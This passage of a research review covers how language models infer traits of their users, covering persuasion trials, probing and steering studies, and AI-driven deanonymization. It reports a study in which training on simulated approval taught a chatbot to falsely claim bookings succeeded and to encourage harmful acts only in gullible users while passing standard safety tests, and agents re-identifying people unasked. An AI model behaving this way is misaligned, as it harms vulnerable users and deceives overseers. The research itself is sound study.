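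Personal information can also change how people relate to an AI system without immediately changing their opinions. *Tailored to you* describes a trial in which Kirk and colleagues varied whether a chatbot could see a participant's earlier conversations. Access did not affect how appealing participants found the chatbot or their social and emotional health, but it led them to see the chatbot more as a friend and less as a tool. Those measures do not show whether participants also became easier to influence.

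### Can a model tell who will change their mind?

A manipulator that wants to pick its targets has to predict who will respond. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict this. It also came closer to studying manipulation than the political trials did, because many of its chatbots had a hidden aim.

In one experiment, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden harmful aim, such as encouraging risky investments, some had a hidden beneficial aim, and some were neutral. Half of the versions in each group received the participant's answers to a questionnaire about background, personality, moral values and life goals. Participants whose chatbot had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of shifting towards the harmful belief.

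The researchers then gave four models the transcripts and each person's initial belief, and asked them to predict the final belief on a 100-point scale. GPT-4o did best. Its predicted changes had a rank correlation of 0.436 with the actual changes, where 1 would mean it put everyone in the right order. The Pearson correlation was 0.460.

These predictions would be a weak basis for choosing targets. People's beliefs moved up or down by 15.7 points on average, so predicting no change for anyone would give an average error of 15.7 points. Only GPT-4o's average error was clearly lower, at 14.3 points. The error was 15.6 for DeepSeek-V3.1, 15.9 for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 16.6 for Llama-3.1-70B.

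Adding the person's profile did not consistently help. GPT-4o's rank correlation rose from 0.436 to 0.443, while its Pearson correlation fell from 0.460 to 0.453. DeepSeek's Pearson correlation improved from 0.384 to 0.424, and the other two models barely changed. The average error fell slightly for all four models, by at most 0.7 points.

Information about a person may still help predict how they will react. The models had already read the whole conversation, including the person's replies to the chatbot's arguments, and those replies may contain most of what a profile would add. A manipulator usually has to choose its target before seeing any replies. The test also measured how well models predict belief change, which is a separate question from whether personalised chatbots caused more of it.

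Shen and colleagues also ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion on the same transcripts. These methods produced nine scores, but only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how far beliefs moved, and that correlation was just 0.137. Measuring manipulative wording seems to be quite different from measuring actual influence.

### What the trials leave out

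Most of the information in these trials is a group profile, such as an age, a party or a set of personality scores, and some is a single opinion. The most individual item is the participant's written explanation in the largest trial, and even that concerns only one issue. No one gave the chatbots anything like Ruth's letters, so the trials provide little evidence about whether specificity makes manipulation worse.

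The choice of control group is another limit. The main comparison in these trials is between a chatbot with information about the participant and one without it. A better design would include a message tailored to somebody else. Suppose researchers randomly assigned people like Ruth to one of four groups, with a chatbot that received:

- no profile
- the profile of a random person
- the profile of a matched control with the same group traits
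- the participant's own profile

Any difference between the first two groups would show the effect of having any profile in the prompt, which might, for example, make the chatbot sound more personal. The gain from replacing a random profile with a matched one would measure the value of knowing the person's group. Only the further gain from using the participant's own profile would be evidence for specificity.

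The trials also report averages, which can conceal a large effect on a few people. Suppose that personalisation moves 2% of people by 30 points and leaves everyone else unchanged. The average gain is then

0.02 × 30 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.6 points.

The pooled gain of 0.43 points in the largest trial could mean that personal information moved everyone by 0.43 points, or that it moved 1.4% of people by 30 points and the rest not at all. These possibilities are very different for the people concerned, but we cannot tell from the average which is right.

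Small trials would probably miss the vulnerable group. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, belief changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points. With that much variation, a trial would need about 21,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.6 points at the usual 5% significance level. If researchers could identify the vulnerable 2% beforehand and test only them, roughly nine people per group would be enough, because the effect would be 30 points. Researchers would need to screen about 900 people to find those 18.

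None of this is evidence that such a minority exists. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues grouped participants by demographic, political and psychological characteristics and found that AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of 49 subgroups. This is consistent with a style of argument that works on nearly everyone. But people who are unusually dependent on a chatbot, or unusually easy to persuade, could be spread across all those subgroups, and this comparison could miss them.

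Researchers cannot ethically have a chatbot exploit vulnerable people to find the worst cases of manipulation. Shen and colleagues, for example, excluded self-harm, illegal activity and severe coercion from their scenarios. Simulated users let researchers look for such cases without exploiting real people.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues studied what a chatbot learns if its developer trains it to please its users. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. The reward was feedback like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chat window, and nobody instructed the chatbot to manipulate anyone.

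The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose makers had trained it to behave safely. Other language models played its users and rated its replies. The researchers used the replies with especially good or bad ratings to adjust the model, through a training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. They then collected new conversations with the adjusted model and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

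The experiment used four kinds of situation, or environments, built from 128,000 different opening prompts. In the first version, every simulated user was exploitable, meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval.

| Environment | Turns | What the chatbot learned | What it had to know about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: a user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | 1 | To encourage the user | Only the stated wish |
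| Booking help: a booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | 2 | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip | Nothing beyond the request |
| Advice: a user is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking | 2 | To leave out the drawbacks | Only the stated doubt |
| Political questions: the wording of a question reveals the user's opinion | 1 | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion | The opinion |

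The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. In most of these situations, the chatbot could do well by treating everyone who made the same request the same way.

The researchers used the therapy experiment to test targeting by mixing exploitable users with ordinary ones. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote a background for each user. These backgrounds implied that exploitable users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent and made their own decisions. Only the exploitable users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful wishes.

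The chatbot learned to encourage the exploitable users and give the rest appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users were exploitable. Encouraging everyone would have lost more approval than it gained, as with the dishonest message in the earlier example.

The trained chatbot therefore met the criterion of causal use, at least by a behavioural test. Only the background texts in the conversation distinguished exploitable users from the rest, and the replies changed with those texts. The chatbot may only have learned to associate certain words about trust and dependence with approval, but that would have been enough to cause the harm.

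The experiment did not require specificity, because "gullible and dependent on the chatbot" describes a group. It did not require details about one person, such as Ruth's particular weakness after a night shift.

It did not require persistence or updating either, since each therapy conversation consisted of a single reply. Training did change the weights, but it taught the model about gullible users in general rather than storing a record of any one of them. A deployed chatbot might still need persistence, because it would have to pick up the signs of gullibility from the current conversation or from a memory of earlier ones, whereas the researchers wrote those signs into the prompt.

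### Why ordinary checks missed it

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) and toxic language. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before training, and some scored better.

A likely reason is that such tests seldom include a user who appears vulnerable. A chatbot that misbehaves only with gullible users will look normal if none of the test questions seems to come from one. Testing it on a random sample of users could also miss the problem. If 2% of users are exploitable, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). If the sample does include one, a single bad reply has little effect on the average score.

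Two attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training throughout the process did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on safety tests, which could falsely reassure a developer. Using another language model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better, but in some cases the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation that the filter did not catch.

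When the researchers gave trained models a hidden space to reason before replying, they found some signs of deliberate strategy, but more often the reasoning presented the harmful reply as good for the user. An auditor who searched the reasoning for a stated plan to exploit somebody could easily find nothing.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

The experiment's main weakness is its simulated users. One language model wrote the signs of gullibility on request, which may have made them unusually easy for another model to detect. Real people seldom come with a description that implies they are easily convinced. Someone may be vulnerable only in one area of life or, like Ruth, only at certain hours. A chatbot that can tell two kinds of fictional user apart might do much worse with real ones.

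The ratings were artificial too. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same model the researchers were training, produced most of them, and GPT-4o-mini produced those in the advice environment. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated feedback does not represent real users in every setting, and they call the advice environment unrealistic. But they argue that a very small minority of users who reward harmful replies would be enough to teach a chatbot to target them. The 2% result supports this, provided the chatbot can recognise those users.

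The experiment also measured approval from simulated users, not changes in anybody's beliefs or behaviour. It can show that training on approval teaches a chatbot to single people out, but not how many real people would follow the bad advice. To test the recognition step without exposing anyone to manipulation, researchers could replace the invented backgrounds with real chat histories from volunteers whose susceptibility they had measured separately, then check whether the trained chatbot still treats the susceptible ones differently.

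## Experiments that read and alter a model's representation of its user

Williams and colleagues did not examine their chatbot's activations, so they could not tell whether these held a summary of the gullible users. Researchers can look for such a summary in open models, whose activations they can read and change.

### How the test works

The usual experiment has five steps. Suppose the trait is being in debt.

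1. Collect many conversations and label each one with the user's trait.
2. Run the conversations through the model under study and record its activations at a chosen layer, one of the successive stages of its calculation. Train a probe to predict the label, and check it on conversations left out of the training.
3. Take the direction the probe found, or the difference between the average activations of the two groups of users. Call it *v*.
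4. Give the model a request, such as where to spend a week off, and have it answer twice, once normally and once with a multiple of *v* added to its activations. The text of the request stays the same.
5. Compare the answers, then repeat the comparison with random directions of the same length.

If steering along a direction *v* makes the suggested hotels cheaper and steering along random directions does not, *v* can affect the answer, but the model may not have been using it before the intervention. Researchers test whether it was by replacing the activations *x* with *x* − (*v*·*x*)*v*, where *v* has length 1. This deletes the part of *x* that lies along *v* and leaves the rest unchanged. If indebted users then get the same hotel suggestions as everyone else, the model had been using that part.

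A probe can read a trait that the model never uses. For example, suppose a model has only two activations, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and recommends a hotel costing 100 + 10*x*₁ dollars. If *x*₂ is 1 for users in debt and 0 for everyone else, a probe that reads *x*₂ always identifies which users are in debt, but changing *x*₂ never changes the price. In a real network, adding a small multiple *N* of the probe's direction *v* to the activations changes an output by about *N*(*w*·*v*), where *w* lists how strongly that output responds to each activation. When *v* is at right angles to *w*, the effect is roughly zero, however accurate the probe is.

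In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) gave the small open model Mistral-7B descriptions of 169 groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, and compared its activations with those groups' real answers to Pew opinion surveys. Descriptions of groups with similar opinions tended to produce similar activations, with a rank correlation of up to 0.63. But replacing the entire description in the prompt with another group's changed the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their error. A probe on one small part of the network came 21 to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers did. The prompts described survey respondents, not people using a chatbot, so these results may not carry over to users.

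### The dashboard study and its follow-up

Much of the work on chatbot users goes back to the 2024 dashboard study, which trained probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Viegas (2024), a co-author, reported in a talk that the probe separating lower-class from upper-class users was 97% accurate. Viegas also asked what such a probe detects. If someone writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe classifies the user as wealthy, but the activations might represent a rich user or just reflect the association between "Rolls-Royce" and wealth.

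Steering can answer part of this question, because it can be tested on a request that mentions nothing expensive. If the suggestions still become more expensive, the wording of the request cannot be the reason. But the steered direction might represent "luxury is the topic" instead of "this user is rich", and either would raise the price. To distinguish the two, one could test the probe on a user who mentions polishing an employer's Rolls-Royce. If the probe detects the user's wealth and not the topic, it should not classify that person as wealthy.

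In their 2025 follow-up, Chen and colleagues used causal mediation analysis to test whether a user's trait, as it appears in the conversation, affects the reply through the model's representation of the user. They first measured how the conversation affected the probe's reading, including the effect of deleting a single word. They then altered the representation and recorded the replies to 120 requests.

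In all the open models tested, changing the representation changed the replies in the same way as stating the trait in the prompt. Gradually raising the represented socioeconomic status also raised the prices of the suggested items gradually. This is more convincing than a single changed answer, because a general disturbance of the network would be unlikely to raise prices step by step.

ChatGPT and LLaMa had role-played the users in the training conversations, so the probes could have learned those models' stereotypes. To test this, the researchers applied the gender probe to Reddit comments by real people who had reported their gender. It was right 89.5% of the time, so it had learned something that also appears in real people's writing. The generated conversations still limited what the probes could learn, and the researchers had to drop the non-binary category partly because the conversations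 confused it with sexual orientation.

### Comparing the reading with the replies

Labels normally record who the user is, but a model can be wrong about the user and act on the mistake. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a study from the research organisation Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore compared internal readings with what they call revealed beliefs, meaning whatever the model's replies imply about the user. For example, if someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, the reply implies that the person lives in Japan.

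They then set two conditions for having found a model's user model, consistency and control. Consistency means that the reading matches the revealed belief. Control, which is the same as causal use, means that altering the activations to change the reading also changes the replies to match. Neither condition requires the reading to fit one person better than others like her.

The researchers read the model's representation of its user by training decoders. A decoder is a language model that receives another model's activations and answers written questions about them, such as which country they represent the user as living in. The training examples covered dozens of traits, and the decoders could also answer questions about some traits left out of training.

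The researchers tested this on PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had also filled in a survey. For the smaller of two Llama models, the decoder's answer matched the participant's stated gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, so it was better at reading the model's conclusion than at identifying the participant's gender. With the larger model, the decoder scored 47%, while asking scored 26% with an open question and 6% with multiple choice.

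These scores come from favourable cases, because the researchers kept only conversations in which the smaller model's replies implied the same gender under two follow-up prompts. They could not find fair prompts for other traits, or for the larger model. For instance, when they asked the Llama models for a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman.

In the control test, the researchers adjusted the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder's output changed, for example from Switzerland to Lebanon, and then had the original model reply. They compared decoders that read a single middle layer with decoders that read every layer. Both kinds read traits about equally well, but only edits made through the all-layer decoders reliably changed the model's replies. Edits made through the single-layer decoders changed the decoder's output but left the replies much the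 same. Reading accuracy alone would therefore have given no reason to prefer either design.

Choi and colleagues also made edits without the decoder. They traced the model's answers to individual neurons, using the method described in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), and found 14 neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. Strengthening the French neurons made the model more likely to give the user's country as France, and the decoder's reading changed too. The test was somewhat contrived because the user asked for a biographical fact box that required the model to fill in a country, which it may never need to do in ordinary conversation.

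### Writing a trait into the model and taking it out

Holmov and colleagues developed Belief Self-Distillation, a method that jointly learns to read and alter a model's representation of its user. One copy of the model processes a conversation, and a second copy receives, in place of the conversation, a list of 128 numbers computed from the first copy's activations. Training adjusts how those numbers are extracted and inserted until the second copy answers multiple-choice questions about the user as the model would after the full conversation. Researchers can then edit the list to change a trait in the model's representation of the user.

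They tried this on 13 traits, including income, mood and trust in AI, in three models. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the edited list flipped 78% of the answers about the chosen trait. Steering the ordinary activations flipped 21%, and random directions flipped 13%. But the edits also flipped, on average, 37% of the answers about the other 12 traits. So if Ruth got different advice after an edit to her inferred income, the cause could be a change in her inferred education or mood.

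Most of those flips were in multiple-choice answers about the user, which is weaker evidence than a change in how the model treats her. The experiments on refusals tested for such a change. When Holmov and colleagues changed the user's inferred intent and kept the request fixed, Llama's refusal rate changed much more than it did with random directions. Changing the inferred gender had no more effect than a random direction.

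*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes user representations in terms of knowledge, intent, emotion and belief. Each attribute occupied a small set of directions in the model's activations, so a single direction from one kind of user to another would capture only part of it. A prompt's position along these directions predicted whether the model would refuse, and altering the activations along them changed the inferred user profile. These results do not show that changing the profile changes whether the model refuses, because the link between position and refusal is a correlation.

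Yan and colleagues removed the directions for individual traits and measured the effect on the film recommendations described earlier. In Mistral-7B, when a conversation hinted at both race and gender, removing the gender direction lowered the share of gender-stereotyped films by 17 percentage points and hardly affected the share of race-stereotyped ones. In Qwen3-8B, when a conversation hinted at race and age, removing the race direction lowered the shares of race-stereotyped and age-stereotyped films by 13 and 10 points. So whether an experimenter can isolate one trait depends on the model and the trait. The design also has the Rolls-Royce problem because, as Yan and colleagues accept, it does not separate a representation of the user's identity from the topics that go with it.

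### What the user wants, and what the user believes

A manipulator would gain more from knowing what a person hopes to hear than from knowing their age or income. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to describe the person who wrote a message and to score that person from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, such as how much they wanted validation, emotional support or information. For messages about personal conflicts and personal advice, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions.

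The researchers trained probes to predict these scores from the activations and then steered along the probes' directions. This changed how readily the models took the user's side, so the assumptions causally affected the models' responses. Steering towards a user who wants objectivity made the models more sycophantic, the opposite of what the researchers expected. A name like "objectivity-seeking" describes how a probe was trained, and adding its direction to the activations may have a different effect from the one the name suggests.

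Wanting reassurance is a trait that millions of people share. Deceiving an overseer over a long period would require a representation of something more specific, such as whether Ruth believes that Monday's typing error was real. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) looked for such representations in a compressed version of Qwen3-8B. GPT-5-mini played users who believed, disbelieved or were unsure about one of 121 claims, such as that the Great Wall is visible from space. After the user revealed a view, the conversation moved to other subjects for three to six turns, then returned to the claim.

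A probe could still identify the user's view, out of three possibilities, with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 57.9% for a baseline that used only word frequencies. When the experimenter prevented the end of the conversation from drawing on the message that had revealed the view, the probe's accuracy fell to between 38 and 40%, a little above the 33% expected by chance. The model seems to have looked the view up in the earlier message when it was needed instead of carrying a summary forward. A probe reading can also change because another person has joined the conversation. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* explores this using age as the example.

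The experimenter tried to steer the model by adding the difference between the "true" and "false" directions, but even large amounts had no reliable effect. This is probably because the directions for different claims had little in common, with an average similarity of about 0.15, where 1 means identical. A direction for "believes the Great Wall is visible from space" would therefore barely help to alter "believes honey goes bad".

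The experiment used one small model, and the experimenter reports a bug in a second kind of causal test. The steering test measured the tone and length of the answers, which need not change when the model's representation of a user's belief does. The result is therefore weak evidence that these representations have no effect on the model's answers. It is better evidence that no single direction represents all such beliefs, so the method that works for age and income cannot simply be extended to a particular person's beliefs.

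### Salary advice in small and large models

In informal experiments posted online in 2026, one person steered three small open models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B, towards treating the user as having higher socioeconomic status. The models' salary recommendations rose by 141%. The experimenter could not steer GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5, and instead tested them with conversations in which two invented users asked the same question about salary. One user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating a flat.

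Gemini later estimated the first user's income at roughly $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at about $85,000, but the salaries it advised were about $147,500 and $145,000, a difference of under 2%. Claude showed a similar pattern, while GPT declined to estimate an income. Answers to requests for books and holidays varied more. A cheerful message with an emoji got more romance novels, and a blunt one got more science fiction and thrillers.

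The experimenter guesses that later training has limited the kinds of question on which an inferred identity may affect the answer. That could explain the results, but so could other things. The experimenter asked for the income estimate only after the salary advice, so the model might not have formed it until then. A good salary for a given job also depends more on the employer than on the applicant's present income. The small models had their activations altered, while the large ones only received different conversations, so the gap between 141% and 2% does not measure an effect of model size. The gap is still a reason for auditors to test several kinds of request before concluding that a trait does not affect a model's answers.

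### Why this is still a group profile

Nearly all these experiments alter a trait that many people have, and the method itself makes that hard to avoid. Suppose that the activations for Ruth's conversation are

*x* = *m* + *g* + *r*

where *m* is the average over all users, *g* is what people with Ruth's group traits have in common, and *r* is whatever remains. To find the direction for debt, researchers average over many users who are in debt and subtract the average over many who are not. The different *r* terms largely cancel in such an average. If they are independent, averaging 100 users shrinks them to about a tenth of their usual size. The direction that remains comes almost entirely from *g*. It would have the same meaning for Ruth as for any other night nurse with a debt and a sister.

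The 14 neurons for France are likewise available for every user whom the model treats as French. Holmov and colleagues found that each user's list of 128 numbers pointed mostly in the same direction as the average list, with a similarity of about 0.9. Since 0.9² is 0.81, about 20% was left to distinguish users, and they call this part user-specific. But the average list described a middle-income European man with no strong politics, so the 20% is everything that separates Ruth from him, including her sex, job and debt. It therefore contains both *g* and *r*.

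Yan and colleagues came closer to studying individual differences. When a conversation hinted at two traits at once, they tried to reconstruct the combined effect on the model's activations from the effects of each hint alone. The fit averaged 0.646, where 1 is perfect, when all the components came from the same set of matched conversations, but only 0.095 when they came from a different set with the same demographic hints. The effect of "young and female" on the activations therefore varies a great deal from one conversation to the next. But this variation may not reflect differences between individuals, because the conversations also differed in subject and wording, and no real person wrote them.

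To personalize chatbots, engineers have built steering directions for individual users. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) subtracts the activations for a generic reply from those for the reply a user wrote to the same prompt. For Ruth, a tired nurse, the result would include everything that distinguishes her writing from a chatbot's. *Fints* (2025) instead contrasts relevant material from the user's history with irrelevant material from other users. This mixes the person with the topic, and the other users are not matched controls. *FleetPilot* (2026), a similar system, cautions that such a contrast has not been shown to isolate the user's preference. Because these directions are constructed from a person's records, they show that someone can steer a model towards one user's style, but not that the model forms a representation of that user on its own.

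### An experiment with two matched users

To test whether a model uses a representation of one individual, researchers would need pairs of people with identical group traits. Suppose Naomi, like Ruth, is a night nurse with a debt and a sister, and the two women have the same age and politics. Each has 20 conversations with the model on the same 20 topics. The researchers remove names and rewrite all the conversations in one plain style, so that spelling and phrasing can't identify the author. They use ten topics to calculate *v*, the model's average activations for Ruth's conversations minus its average for Naomi's. Because the women's group traits are the same, *g* cancels and the difference comes from *r*.

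They then take one of Naomi's remaining conversations and end it with a fixed request, such as help answering a sister's question about money. Beforehand, they record the unaltered model's reply after Ruth's conversation on that topic, *a*ᵣ, and its reply after Naomi's, *a*ₙ. If the two replies are no more different than repeated replies to the same woman, that request cannot test anything. Otherwise the researchers add *v* to the activations during Naomi's conversation and calculate

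*S* = log *p*(*a*ᵣ) − log *p*(*a*ₙ)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each reply. If *v* carries information about Ruth that the model uses, *S* should rise.

The researchers should test directions that lead from Naomi to other matched nurses as well as random directions, which are not a sufficient control on their own. Any direction away from Naomi might weaken the influence of her details, which would lower *p*(*a*ₙ) and raise *S* without adding anything about Ruth. *S* should therefore rise more with the direction toward Ruth than with those toward the other nurses. The researchers should also check that probe readings for job, age and debt stay the same, because the edits by Holmov and colleagues often changed traits they were not meant to change.

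A positive result could still come from one other difference between Ruth and Naomi. If Ruth hides her debt from her sister and Naomi does not, *v* might represent "keeps money secrets from family", which is true of many people. The researchers could repeat the test with a nurse who keeps the same secret, then with one who also agrees to things after a night shift. If the result is still positive as the controls share more of Ruth's traits, there is stronger evidence that the model is using a representation of Ruth herself.

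A negative result would need a second test, because the facts about Ruth may not lie along one direction, just as the beliefs about the Great Wall and honey did not. The researchers could copy the activations from the end of Ruth's conversation into Naomi's, which contains the same request, and check whether the model then gives the reply Ruth would have received.

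## Privacy: tests of inference and re-identification

The experiments on activations mostly found group traits. Privacy researchers usually test a system from the outside, by giving it something a person wrote and checking what it can work out about the author.

These tests require different amounts of specificity. A system that reads Ruth's unsigned forum post about her secret loan needs no specificity to guess that the author is a nurse. It also needs none to build a profile that adds her age and her debt, as long as many other people fit the profile. It needs specificity to pick out Ruth's record from a collection, even if the records carry numbers instead of names. To name her, it must also connect the record to something with her name on it.

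### Guessing a trait

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues had language models infer traits such as location, occupation and income from people's Reddit posts. Larger models did better. *Language Models Model Us* notes that Staab and colleagues compared the models with what human investigators could discover, whereas its own test on dating profiles used the profile writers' answers about themselves.

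That test gave GPT-3.5-turbo about 300 words per person. Besides gender, the model did well on education, with 79% accuracy against 55.6% for a baseline based on population shares, and on ethnicity, with 82% against 60.2%. Dropping profiles that contained gendered words lowered its accuracy on gender only from 90% to 88%, so it relied mostly on subtler clues.

Age was less clear. The model was right 66% of the time and the baseline 53.2%, but the model's probabilities were slightly worse. The researchers scored them with

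Σ(*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

where *pᵢ* is the probability given to label *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 for the true label and 0 for the others. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. A model that is 95% sure an author is over 30, and is wrong, scores 1.8, while one that is 55% sure scores only 0.6. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.53 on age and the baseline 0.50, because the model was too often confident and wrong. Rescaling its probabilities to match how often it was right improved the score to 0.31, although its accuracy rose by only one point. Someone with enough known answers to do this rescaling can learn which guesses to rely on without making better guesses.

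Correctly guessing one of these labels would be a loss of privacy for Ruth if she had kept it to herself, even though each label fits millions of people.

### Building a profile

Later systems collect many traits at once. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoProfiler, a 2025 system in which four AI agents together extract traits from pseudonymous accounts. Its developers reported 85 to 92% accuracy. If errors on different traits were independent, a profile of five traits would be entirely correct 44 to 66% of the time.

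Ordinary traits can single someone out when combined, as Ruth's birthday and town did when added to her group traits. Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, date of birth and gender are enough to single out 87% of people in the United States.

### Picking out a record

Researchers measure re-identification by recall, the share of findable people that the system identifies, and precision, the share of its answers that are correct. A system that answers only when it is very confident usually has high precision and low recall.

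Precision also depends on how many of the people have a match to find. Suppose a system tries to match 10,000 unsigned accounts to a list of named people, and every author is on the list. It names the right person for 5,000 accounts and the wrong person for 200, so its precision is 96%. Now suppose only 100 of the authors are on the list. At the same rates, the system gets 50 of them right and 2 wrong. If it also names somebody for 1% of the 9,900 authors who are not on the list, it makes another 99 mistakes. Recall is still 50%, but precision is now 50/151, or 33%. The general formula is

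precision = π*R* / (π*R* + π*M* + (1 − π)*F*)

where π is the share of people who have a match, *R* is recall, *M* is the rate of wrong answers for people who have a match, and *F* is the rate of answers for people who have none.

Re-identification is harder in a larger pool because more people resemble the target. By the earlier calculation, a pool ten times larger requires another 3.3 bits of information.

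*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of matching on film ratings that Netflix once released without names. An AI agent received two of a person's ratings, with the stars and dates slightly altered, and had to find that person's numbered record among those of 1,000 users. GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, which the paper's summary compares with 56.0% for a classical matching method. But that method allowed date differences of only up to 14 days, while the researchers had shifted dates by up to 21. When they allowed differences of up to 21 days, its success rate rose to 60.2%. Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time, with large differences between runs. With four or more ratings, both models and both versions of the classical method exceeded 90%. The gain therefore came from one model in the hardest setting.

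Lermen and colleagues ran a similar test on Reddit comments. They split each person's history into two halves a year apart and had a system match the halves in a pool of 10,000. It matched about a third of people at 99% precision, so what people write can identify them even after the topics of the day have changed. In a separate test with film discussions, recall at 90% precision rose from 3.1% for people who mentioned one film in both places to 48.1% for people who mentioned ten or more. This supports the prediction that persistence makes re-identification worse because details accumulate, though they can accumulate on a public forum without the AI system storing anything.

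In these experiments everyone had a match. Lermen and colleagues also calculated that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their method would find at least 9% of those who did, at 90% precision. That figure is fragile because it requires the system to name a wrong match for no more than about one in a million of the people without one. The experiment included only about 5,000 such people, so even if the system made no mistakes on them, its error rate could be much higher than one in a million.

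### Putting a name to it

Lermen and colleagues tested re-identification on accounts from Hacker News, a technology forum, whose owners had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the names and links, then had an AI agent with web search try to identify the owners. The agent named 251 of the 338 people, 226 of them correctly (67% recall, 90% precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These people had not tried to hide, so a careful pseudonymous user would probably be harder to identify.

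A larger experiment searched for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 90% precision, recall was 68.3% in a pool of 1,000 accounts and 55.2% in the full pool. Extrapolating to a million accounts gives a recall of about 45%.

This experiment is also close to a test with matched controls. Choosing the most similar profile identified 4.4% of people at 99% precision. Having a language model compare the closest candidates with each other raised recall to 45.1%. Those candidates already resembled the target, so the model must have used details that distinguished the person from similar people. The controls were not strictly matched, because similarity was based on more than group traits, but the result is still better evidence of specificity than a high score against random strangers.

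In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, after redacting some details, and several groups have studied them. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that 24 of the 125 scientists interviewed discussed published work, and matched six of those 24 interviews to specific publications. Some of these publications were theses, which have a single author, but matching an interview to a paper with several authors only narrows down who the interviewee might be.

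| Study | Interviews tried | Matches judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who discussed publications | 6 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9, with 2 more judged wrong |
| Ko and colleagues | The scientists' interviews | 6 |

In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) later examined all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. The rates depend heavily on which interviews researchers count. For example, nine matches are 27% of 33 interviews but 7% of all 125 scientists. The studies may also have identified some of the same people. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the matches against a list of participants.

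Some participants had criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their own skills, which could hurt them if readers knew who they were. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews so that they would know whom each one described. They based the interviews on real people who had described themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about their work. The five best of 15 system configurations identified the person behind 47.0 to 48.3% of the interviews. Without web search, three models with openly available weights identified 15 to 28% from what they had learned in training. The people in this test had chosen to be visible online, so the results do not estimate the risk to somebody like Ruth.

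Wen and Li then took 143 interviews in which at least one configuration had identified the person, and masked the names of people, places and organisations. At least one system still identified the person in 85.3% of them. The remaining clues were ordinary phrases, such as a role combined with a project and a span of years. Removing obviously identifying words therefore does little to prevent re-identification when a combination of ordinary details points to one person.

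### Matches nobody asked for

Ko and colleagues built InferLink to test whether agents identify people during ordinary work. Each case had two artificial tables of ten records, one of them anonymous, and exactly one person appeared in both. The request could be an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, or an explicit request to find a match. The percentages below show how often each model identified the shared person.

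| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find one particular customer | 72% | 85% | 98% |
| Ordinary analysis, with an instruction to protect privacy | 5% | 0% | 7% |

The first row shows that re-identification can happen without anyone intending it. It probably overstates how often this happens, because the researchers kept only tasks that required both tables. Matching rows may have been a sensible step toward the answer, and the pool of ten records was very small. The privacy instruction worked well here and lowered task completion only modestly, by 5 to 10 percentage points in ordinary analysis.

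Privacy instructions can hide part of the problem. In tests by Wen and Li, a privacy instruction cut average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where the system withheld the name, its searches had already found it, and 58% of those answers still described the person in detail. An auditor who read only the final answers would miss the searches. A description such as "a research fellow in biochemical engineering" with two named institutions would probably be enough to identify the person.

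### What an agent's choices give away

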